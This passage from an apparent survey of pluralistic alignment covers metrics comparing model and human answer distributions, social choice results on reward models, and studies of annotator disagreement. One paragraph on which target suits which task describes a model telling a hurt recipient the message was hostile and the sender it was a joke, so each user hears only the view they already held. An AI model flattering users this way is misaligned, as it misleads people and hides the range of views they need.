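This distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one set of proportions into the other. A model that always answers "hostile" has a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4 from the readers. A model that answers 70% hostile, 30% teasing and 0% praise has a distance of 0.1, and so does one that answers 70%, 20% and 10%, but the first never gives the praise reading, which one reader in ten holds.

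Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes between these last two models. It compares each set of proportions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of P(y) × log(P(y) / M(y)). It measures how much more likely P's typical answers are under P than under M. KL(P‖Q) would be infinite if the model never gave an answer that some people give. Using the midpoint M avoids this because every answer that people or the model give has a nonzero probability under M. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0 when the proportions are identical to 1 when they have no answers in common.

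The table compares five hypothetical models with the hundred readers. The second-to-last column shows how often the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen reader. The last column shows the model's average logarithmic score, which is explained below.

| Hostile / teasing / praise (%) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Agreement with a random reader | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
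| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.236 | 60% | −∞ |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 51% | −∞ |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 49% | −0.93 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.20 | 0.052 | 36% | −1.03 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 46% | −0.90 |

By Jensen–Shannon divergence, dropping the praise reading is about five times as bad as taking the same ten points from teasing. But a model that drops praise scores almost the same as one that gives it three times as often as it should (0.053 and 0.052). Neither measure alone shows which opinions the model has left out. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting separately how the model treats uncommon answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) does something similar, using a second divergence for the less popular answers.

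Questions without a dominant answer are common. According to *Demographic Pluralism*, no answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results.

Some papers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and some use natural logarithms. The same comparison between the readers and the model that always says "hostile" can therefore appear as 0.24, 0.49, 0.16 or 0.40, so anyone comparing two papers needs to know which version each used.

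### Why accuracy favours a single answer

Suppose an evaluator picks one of the hundred readers at random and checks whether the model's answer matches that reader's. A model that always says "hostile" matches 60% of the time. A model that answers in the readers' proportions matches 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. The second model scores lower even though it reproduces the readers' proportions exactly, and a developer who trains for accuracy will push it towards saying "hostile" every time.

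A logarithmic score removes this incentive. The model states a probability for each reading, the evaluator picks a reader, and the model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that reader's choice. If the model's probabilities are q_h, q_t and q_p, its average score is

0.6 ln(q_h) + 0.3 ln(q_t) + 0.1 ln(q_p)

If a model assigns 70% to hostile, 20% to teasing and 10% to the third interpretation, moving a tiny probability ε from hostile to teasing improves its average score. The score gains about 0.3ε/0.2 = 1.5ε, because 30% of readers chose teasing, and loses about 0.6ε/0.7 = 0.86ε, because 60% chose hostile. Such moves stop helping only when 0.6/q_h, 0.3/q_t and 0.1/q_p are all equal, where each q is the model's probability for that interpretation. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this happens only at 60, 30, 10. In general, if the readers' proportions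 are P and the model's are Q, the model's average score falls short of the best possible by KL(P‖Q), which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

Accuracy has no such balancing point. Moving probability ε from "teasing" to "hostile" always gains 0.6ε and loses 0.3ε, so the best policy is to move all of the probability on "teasing" to "hostile".

In the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text using a logarithmic score. Sorensen and colleagues point out that if many people reply to the same question online, this training pushes a model to give each reply about as often as those people did. They add that the later training on human preferences lacks this property. In the first stage, the model learns to match the population that wrote the text.

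Under the logarithmic score, one reader who chooses praise is enough to give the 70, 30, 0 model a score of minus infinity. That may be fair if the model really gives praise no probability, but an evaluator who sees only a sample of its answers can't be sure that it does. A model that matches the readers perfectly has a 12% chance of never answering "praise" in 20 runs. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that sampled answers, the probabilities a model gives to the first word of each option, and the percentages it reports when asked are different measurements. Small samples of readers can also miss an answer. If the evaluator had asked ten readers instead of a hundred, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them chose praise, and a model that left it out would then look correct.

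### A perfect match that is wrong for everyone

Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and two possible answers. In the first group 80% of people choose answer A, and in the second 20% do. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Across both groups combined, the actual and predicted shares for A are both 50%, so the total variation distance is 0, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

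The same thing can happen with the office message. Of the 50 readers who know the sender, 30% read it as hostile, 56% as teasing and 14% as praise. Among the 50 strangers, the split is 90%, 4% and 6%. A model that swaps the two groups still matches the overall split of 60%, 30% and 10%, but its distance from each group is again 0.6. If a user explained that the sender is an old friend, the model would interpret the message as strangers do.

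The remedy is to report each group separately, but smaller groups give less reliable figures. Among the 50 acquaintances, 14% chose praise, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, and dividing the group further by age would widen that margin. Wu and Bodhwani want the size of each group reported with its results. They also want tests to include questions on which the groups agree, to catch models that produce false differences.

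For steerable pluralism they propose a measure of whether an instruction brings the model closer to the group it names:

Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D can be any distance between proportions. Suppose the model's default is 60, 30, 10, which is a total variation distance of 0.30 from the acquaintances' answers. When told to answer as someone who knows the sender, it answers "teasing" every time. The shift is in the right direction, but the distance rises to 0.44 and Δ is −0.14, because the model now gives a single answer for a group with mixed opinions. If it had moved to 35, 50, 15, the distance would have fallen to 0.06 and Δ would be 0.24.

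### Which target suits which task

Advice usually calls for Overton pluralism. Someone deciding how to reply to "Nice work, genius" needs to know which readings are plausible. Sorensen and colleagues argue that showing people several judgments side by side encourages them to deliberate instead of reacting. This only works if each user sees the range. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can cover many views across all its conversations and still agree with every individual user. It might tell a hurt recipient that the message was hostile and tell the sender that it was obviously a joke, so each hears only the reading they already held. Evaluators can catch this by measuring coverage in each response and including questions that reveal what the user already thinks.

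A researcher simulating a population, for example to test a survey before paying to run it, needs distributional pluralism. The model should then answer "sincere praise" one time in ten, even if that reading is poor. The same variation would be a fault in customer support, where two people with the same question should get the same answer.

A tool for one community needs steerable pluralism. For example, a forum whose members insult each other affectionately may want a moderation model that reads messages as its members do. Someone still has to decide which attributes the model can be steered toward, and Sorensen and colleagues note that very broad attributes can lead to stereotyping.

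None of the three definitions is enough for a one-time decision. A moderator can describe every reading of a message but must still either remove it or leave it up, and describing the readings does not determine which to do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models given clinical dilemmas discussed most of the values on both sides (0.86 on average, where 1 is full coverage) before recommending one option.

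For such decisions, Sorensen and colleagues define a **jury-pluralistic benchmark**. It records how each member of a chosen jury rates each outcome, then combines the ratings using an explicit rule called a welfare function. Suppose three jurors rate "leave the message up" at 9, 9 and 1, and "leave it up but speak to the sender" at 6, 6 and 5. The first outcome has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but the second is better for the least satisfied juror, 5 against 1. The benchmark doesn't settle which rule is right, but it keeps the individual ratings, so anyone who dislikes the rule can apply another.

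Stray and colleagues propose a different rule for politically contested questions, which they call maximum equal approval. They first discard any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining responses, known as the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Suppose the two sides' approval is 0.90 and 0.40 for one response, 0.70 and 0.68 for another, and 0.50 and 0.50 for a third. The third is discarded, despite its equal approval, because both sides prefer the second. The second is then chosen over the first because its gap is smaller. This rule measures how much people approve of a response, which is different from whether they find their own view in it, so a response could do well on one test and badly on the other.

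A **trade-off steerable benchmark** tests whether one model can adapt to people who weight the qualities of an answer differently. Suppose a blunt reply about the message scores 0.9 for candour and 0.3 for kindness, while a gentle one scores 0.4 and 0.9. One user weights candour at 80% and kindness at 20%, and another does the reverse. A model that gives the first user the blunt reply and the second the gentle one scores 0.78 + 0.80 = 1.58. A model that always gives the gentle reply scores 1.30. The calculation assumes that people can trade candour against kindness on a common scale, but Berlin denied that all values can be compared this way. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their benchmark is incompatible with his kind of pluralism. A simpler multi-objective benchmark avoids the problem by reporting each score separately, but it may not produce a single winner.

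### Popular falsehoods and false balance

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or wide support, and these two conditions can conflict. If millions of people believe something that the evidence plainly contradicts, the belief still has wide support and so falls within the window of reasonable answers. The definition has no exception for cases where another answer is demonstrably correct, so a chatbot that followed it literally would have to present the belief.

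This would be false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when clear evidence or consensus supports one side. Its example is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning this. According to the paper, the habit often comes from a journalist's honest wish to avoid bias.

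Sorensen and colleagues foresaw the problem and offer two remedies. Developers can further restrict what counts as reasonable, and a model can state how much support or certainty each answer has. Whether the model should state support or certainty depends on the question. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) gives an example of an Overton response that reports what "many", "others" and "a few" people think about whether governments may moderate social media. Reporting support works for a question of values like this one, but if the question were where Obama was born, the model would have to report the evidence, because the number of doubters has no bearing on the answer.

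Educators have argued about a similar problem, which is how to tell controversial issues from settled ones. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) starts from the principle that teachers should teach settled issues directively, guiding pupils to the answer, and controversial issues nondirectively. The philosopher Michael Hand proposed an epistemic criterion, by which an issue is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. A criterion based on whether enough people disagree could make the Holocaust controversial. Hand defends the epistemic criterion against later objections in *Revisited*, and *When to Teach for Belief* offers a "tempered defence" of it.

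For a chatbot, the epistemic criterion would mean dropping the popularity condition on questions of fact. Somebody would then have to judge the evidence, and people who distrust that judge will not accept the result. Evidence often can't settle questions of value, so there is more reason to consider popularity there. Stray and colleagues follow roughly this division. They test responses on whether to tax carbon, but not on whether the climate is changing.

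Interpretations of the office message can fall on both sides of this distinction. If the full thread shows that the remark was a joke, "the sender meant to insult me" is a popular falsehood. A chatbot that has seen the thread should say so, but should still give more than one view on whether the joke was disrespectful.

A reading can also have suggestive evidence but almost no popular support. For example, one reader might recognise "Nice work, genius" as a line from a film that both colleagues love. This reading counts as reasonable, but an evaluator who finds views only by polling people would probably miss it.

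### How many views are there?

Coverage depends on how the evaluator divides opinion into views. Suppose the evaluator splits "hostile" into contempt, with 35 readers, and irritation, with 25. A response that says only "this is hostile, whether out of contempt or irritation" now covers two of four views instead of one of three, so its score rises from 0.33 to 0.50 although neither the response nor the readers have changed. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same effect in models that combine several perspectives with equal weights, where splitting one perspective increases its influence.

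Weighting views by the number of people who hold them removes this effect, since 35 and 25 readers still add up to 60. But it also lets a response ignore a minority with little penalty again. Measures of proportions depend on the categories too. If a model matches 60, 30, 10 exactly but attributes all the hostility to contempt, its distance from the readers' proportions is 0 before the split and 0.25 after it.

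Researchers have therefore looked for ways to count views that do not depend on one person's list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants to write their own opinions and then vote on other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers chose the number of groups for each question based on how cleanly the groups separated. The advantage of grouping by votes is that two differently worded opinions count as the same view if the same people endorse both. However, the method puts each person in only one group, so it does not represent well a reader who finds two interpretations equally good.

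*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) instead breaks people's answers into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model covers. This probably produces longer lists, since one person's opinion may contain several claims. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* treats human responses as points in a space and looks for regions that the model's responses fail to reach, so it needs no list. Using a language model to count viewpoints is risky, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text.

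None of these methods finds the true number of views, and there may not be one. Evaluators can at least settle the list of views before they see any model's answers, then check whether their ranking of models stays the same when they divide the views more coarsely and more finely. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call scores like theirs "situated measures, not universal truths".

### When the population is prejudiced

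Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that under distributional pluralism, a harmful opinion, such as a prejudice, will be common in the model's answers if it is common in the population. They propose filtering out unreasonable answers first, then matching the population's proportions only among the answers that remain.

Suppose 20 of the 60 readers who called the message hostile did so only because the sender has a foreign name. A developer removes those 20 judgments, which leaves 40, 30 and 10 out of 80, or 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. A model that matches these percentages has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the original hundred readers. The model that dropped sincere praise had the same distance, so distance from the raw data can't be used to tell a model that removes a prejudice from one that ignores a minority.

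Wu and Bodhwani reply that description should be kept separate from the choice of what to do with it. They want evaluators to state whether a model is meant to estimate what people think or to deliberately alter that estimate, and if so, how. A sociologist studying how names affect the way people read messages needs the unfiltered figures, prejudice included. A company whose chatbot advises employees has good reason to use the filtered figures, but it should say who decided which 20 judgments to remove and why.

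## Mathematical results on combining conflicting judgments

Once developers have decided whose judgments to keep, they must still combine them if the system can give only one output. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey its use in alignment in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They argue that fitting one reward model to people who really disagree amounts to holding an election, even if nobody chose the voting rule.

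### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model uses the gap between two responses' scores to calculate the chance that a person prefers the first to the second. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. If 55% of people choose response A over response B, the model treats everyone as leaning slightly towards A. It cannot represent a group in which 55% are sure of A and 45% are equally sure of B.

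Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, a model trained on people's comparisons of responses ranks each response by its Borda count, which is its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

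At the best fit, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. If B had more total wins than A but not a higher score, the model would predict no more wins for B than for A, which contradicts this equality. So the response with more wins must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose 100 people compare three replies about the message "Nice work, genius". Reply A calls the message hostile. Replies B and C both call it friendly teasing, but C is clumsily worded. From best to worst, the 55 people who hear an insult rank the replies A, B, C, and the 45 who hear a joke rank them B, C, A.

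| Reply | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hostile) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (teasing) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (teasing, clumsy) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

Reply A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. If we set A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. Without C, A scores 0.20 higher than B. Including C therefore changes the winner from A to B, even though everyone ranks C below B.

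Whether this is a defect depends on what the replies contain. If C is a worse copy of B, the teasing reading wins because it appears twice. But if B were "this could be a dig or a joke, so ask" and C were "this is a joke", people might well rank the replies the same way, and B would be a sensible compromise that nobody puts last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the intuition behind Borda, which favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. The votes are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can distinguish them.

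Near-copies are common because language models tend to express the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but its guarantee holds only if people are almost indifferent between near-copies. In this example everyone prefers B to C, so the guarantee doesn't apply. With half the weight on A and a quarter each on B and C, B still comes first, by 0.60 to 0.525 (counting each reply as tying with itself).

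Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 people who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with a total of 1.10, against 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B.

Developers can use Copeland's rule instead of Borda by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each response beats, and under it A wins. More generally, according to *Differential Voting* (2026), the loss function (the formula that penalises wrong predictions in training) determines which voting rule the reward model follows.

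### What Arrow's theorem rules out

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet three conditions together:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
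- **Independence:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

One way to prove this is to look for ever smaller groups that always get their way. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree about a pair. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. A preliminary lemma shows that a group is decisive on every pair if it prevails on even one pair while everyone else disagrees. Now divide a decisive group into Reds and Blues, call everyone else Greens, and suppose they rank three options as follows:

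- Reds: x, y, z
- Blues: y, z, x
- Greens: z, x, y

The Reds and Blues both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z. If x also ranks above z, the Reds have prevailed against everyone else. If x does not rank above z, then y ranks above x, and the Blues have prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument eventually leaves one decisive person, the dictator.

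If the three groups are equal in size, these rankings also produce a Condorcet cycle, in which two-thirds of people prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z and two-thirds prefer z to x. A single score for each option can't reproduce a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. The proof must assume that preferences vary enough, since the two camps in the example above produce no cycle however many people join them.

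Arrow's theorem leaves room for fair aggregation, though people sometimes take it to mean otherwise. With only two options, majority rule meets all three conditions. Borda meets two of them and gives up independence, which is why reply C mattered. If the options lie on a line, say from mild to severe, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, majorities do not form cycles. The theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that adds up how strongly people feel, provided that their feelings are comparable. It also doesn't apply to a system that gives several answers instead of ranking them.

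### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Borda at least ranks one response above another when everyone prefers it. In practice, a reward model must score responses it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the text and cannot set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can then score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. These methods can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the model could represent that ranking.

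Suppose the counterexample's two features are how strongly a reply warns the recipient and how clear it is. The larger of two camps values both equally, while the smaller wants less warning and doesn't care about clarity. The replies that people compare differ mainly in warning. For some camp sizes, the best fit gives all the weight to warning and none to clarity.

Both camps would prefer a near-copy of one reply with 0.01 less warning and 0.02 more clarity. For the larger camp, the gain in clarity outweighs the loss in warning, while the smaller camp prefers the near-copy because it warns less. But the reward model scores it lower than the original because it has learned to reward only warning.

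Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use the analogy of a limited budget to explain why the model doesn't also give some weight to clarity. When people disagree about a pair, a wide gap between the scores increases the loss whichever option scores higher, so the model can spread the scores only so far. Common comparisons and large differences use up most of that budget, so a small difference that everyone agrees on may get the wrong sign.

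Unanimity can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks. For weighted sums, they showed that unanimity holds in an idealised setting where the differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which pairs to show people.

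These proofs show that such failures are possible, not that they are common, and large groups of annotators rarely agree completely anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, because a reply could then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that meets both of their conditions, so the failure comes from the usual fitting method, not from weighted sums themselves.

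### Votes without strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the service for most users but greatly harms those who need the money.

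Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. Each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, and a method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Each person chooses between two responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how reliably they pick the one they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

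(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses an example in which votes can't identify a valuable response. Suppose β = 5 and about 5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 95% value the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.02. The minority's preference is 50 times as strong, but its effect on votes is only about 20 times as large. When comparing the special response with another, minority members choose the one they prefer 99% of the time and majority members 52.5% of the time, against 50% if they had no preference. With the right group sizes, these opposing effects cancel and every comparison splits 50–50. The special response is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but nobody can find it except by guessing.

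Standard reward learning can do worse than this limit. For large β, Gölz and colleagues put its distortion between roughly β and a multiple of β². The distortion can grow exponentially in β when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as training usually does.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in a vote, instead of scoring responses. In the example with replies A, B and C, it always gives A, since a majority prefers A to everything else. In the three-way cycle, it gives each option a third of the time. It can therefore produce varied answers, but it isn't a method of distributional pluralism, which would also preserve the views of the 45.

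Other results from 2026 depend on what else the developer knows. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. This is compatible with Gölz and colleagues' result because the assumptions differ. In the 2026 model, values are weighted sums of known features, and everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so no small group can care 50 times as much as everyone else. Even then, one comparison per person does not reveal how unequally people benefit, because an evenly split vote could come from people who hardly care or from two bitterly opposed camps. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

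*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the answer vary with what the system knows about the user. Suppose half of users value only response 1 and the other half only response 2. Any fixed mix gives an average value of 0.5, but giving each half its favourite yields 1. The method achieves the same limit on distortion as Nash learning for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable case, because one person's cup has no effect on anyone else's. When groups interpret a shared message differently, giving each group its favourite interpretation risks agreeing with every user.

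### One reward for everyone, or the best deal for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model must serve a distinctive minority. They proved that the distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data and D is a limit on the size of the features. ε measures how much further the group's preferences are from other people's than other people's are from one another. The factor 1 − η is nine times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the data as for one that supplies 90%.

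The proof works because fitting one model to everyone averages their preferences, weighted by group size. A small group's unusual preferences are far from this average. Because predicted choices change only gradually with the model's parameters, the fitted parameters must also be far from those that suit the group. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar bound for the finished language model.

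They also trained reward models on the choices of two groups simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the models' accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42%, worse than chance, for the second.

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, which somewhat overstates it. The theorem shows that a shared model puts a distinctive group at some disadvantage, as any compromise would, but it does not show that another single model would be fairer to everyone. They propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. They take this max-min rule from the egalitarian tradition in social choice.

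To identify the worst-off group, the rule must compare rewards across groups, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide a common scale for doing so. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices the model predicts for that group, because those depend only on the differences between rewards, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Somebody must therefore first decide what counts as zero for each group.

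### Conflict within one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that may conflict, whereas the results above assume that each voter has a settled preference. For each comparison, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If one total is clearly higher, the person has a preference. If both are low, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley must hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

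Bradley–Terry keeps only the difference between the total evidence for each reply. Suppose a reader thinks the recipient deserves a frank warning but also that nobody should spoil a friendship over three words. The evidence might be 0.45 for both the hostile reply and the teasing one. For a reader who doesn't care, it might be 0.02 for each. The difference is 0 in both cases, so the model predicts that each reader is equally likely to choose either reply, although only the conflicted reader would strongly object if either consideration were ignored. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided made it possible to learn their preferences with considerably fewer questions.

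A different problem arises when a priority concerns a whole policy. For example, a moderator might want deletions not to fall more heavily on one group of employees. Whether she should delete a given message then depends on what happens to all the others, which a comparison about one message leaves out. Flanigan and Si proved that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal some priorities of this kind at all, even if the researcher knows in advance that they may exist. More of these comparisons would not help, so the researcher has to ask people about the policy directly.

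### Whose reading prevails when there can be only one

Suppose a company's message filter must treat the message "Nice work, genius" the same way for everyone. Sixty readers hear an insult and 40 do not. Their ratings of three possible actions, out of 10, are as follows.

| Action | The 60 who hear an insult | The 40 who do not | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
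| Hide it behind a warning | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Deliver it | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 3 |

Majority rule deletes the message. Choosing the option with the highest average score delivers it, because the 40 care more. The worst-off-group rule hides it behind a warning. The same people's opinions therefore lead to three different outcomes, and mathematics alone cannot determine which is right.

Majority rule needs the least information and doesn't reward exaggeration when there are two options, but it lets a mild preference among 60 people outweigh a strong one among 40. Average welfare corrects this, but only if a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 60 changed their rating for deletion from 6 to 10, deletion's average would rise to 6.0 and they would get their way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with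 the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

The worst-off-group rule protects minorities best, but it doesn't account for their size. It would still hide the message if the groups were split 99 to 1 instead of 60 to 40. The result also depends on how the groups are defined, since a small group with a strong grievance can control the outcome if it is counted separately. The rule seems most defensible when the harm to a minority is serious and the burden on everyone else is small, as with the Pell Grants.

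The Borda count does not always agree with majority rule or average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three responses in which 60% of people value the first at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first response wins both head-to-head votes by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2. Borda still chooses the second because it beats the third by 90 to 10.

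All these rules decide what to do. Votes have a different role when there is a fact to find, such as what the sender meant. Standard statistical fitting treats people as noisy observers of one truth. Under Ge and colleagues' distinction, that makes sense when the question is what the sender meant, but not when people differ over values.

### When the answer can hold several views

Unlike the filter, a chatbot can give several readings of the message when someone asks about it. Ge and colleagues' 2026 paper on few queries measures the value of such a set by what they call top-choice welfare, where each person's value for the set is their value for the option in it that they value most. If the company let each employee choose a filter setting, the 60 could delete the message and the 40 could receive it. The average value would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, compared with 5.8 from the best single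 action.

This measure assumes that people lose nothing when the set also contains options they dislike. That is reasonable for a menu of settings but less reasonable for a chatbot's reply, because a worried reader has to read all of it and may remember only the worst part.

Some aggregation also remains, because a short reply may have room for only two readings, and someone must choose which to include and which to put first. If that reply is then one of several candidates in training, the reward model scores it like any other, and whether it ranks first again depends on the voting rule and the other candidates.

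## Studies of why human raters disagree

Any rule for combining votes assumes that each vote records what somebody thinks. If some of the 40 readers who found no insult in "Nice work, genius" had missed a word, a rule that protects minority views would be protecting their mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of the disagreement in labelled data comes from interpretation and how much from error. The answer depends on the items, the instructions, and how error is defined.

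### From noise to human label variation

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against treating disagreement as error. They listed several "myths" of annotation, including the belief that every example has one correct interpretation. Their CrowdTruth method gave each item to many crowd workers and used the spread of answers as a sign of how clear the item was.

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement would shrink with more raters. They used natural language inference, a standard exercise in which a person reads a premise and a hypothesis and says whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In judgments from 50 crowd workers on nearly 500 pairs, they found disagreements that they could not attribute to noise. Barbara Plank named this phenomenon human label variation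 in 2022.

None of this work separated sound readings from slips. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, designed a study to do that.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

The study used 500 premise–hypothesis pairs from ChaosNLI, an earlier collection with 100 crowd judgments per pair. The four annotators were the paper's first author and three Master's students in computational linguistics. They gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, they saw all the anonymized explanations for each pair, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

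In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation. Two chose neutral because the premise mentions only how low the price can go, and all four accepted that reasoning. The fourth chose contradiction, reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5. This annotator later changed their mind, but two of the other three accepted the explanation. Contradiction therefore counts as legitimate variation rather than an error only if the other annotators, not the one who chose it, decide whether the explanation is valid.

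Annotators initially gave the 500 pairs 878 distinct labels, then rejected 129 of their own (15%) on review. This raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels with an explanation that at least two other annotators accepted, 642 labels remained and agreement reached 0.69. If every label beyond one per pair counts as disagreement, self-review removed about a third of it and review by other annotators about three-fifths.

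By either test, errors accounted for much of the disagreement, but a good deal remained. These proportions shouldn't be generalized to ordinary data, because ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

The method may also fail to isolate mistakes. The annotators read one another's arguments before reconsidering, so some may have been persuaded to change their minds. If a reader first takes the office message as an insult, then switches after seeing a good argument that it was teasing, the first reading wasn't necessarily a mistake. The figure of 0.69 is also partly a product of the method, since removing the labels that colleagues reject leaves the labels they accept. And annotators often stood by their own explanations. Of 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed either test, 92 failed only because colleagues rejected them.

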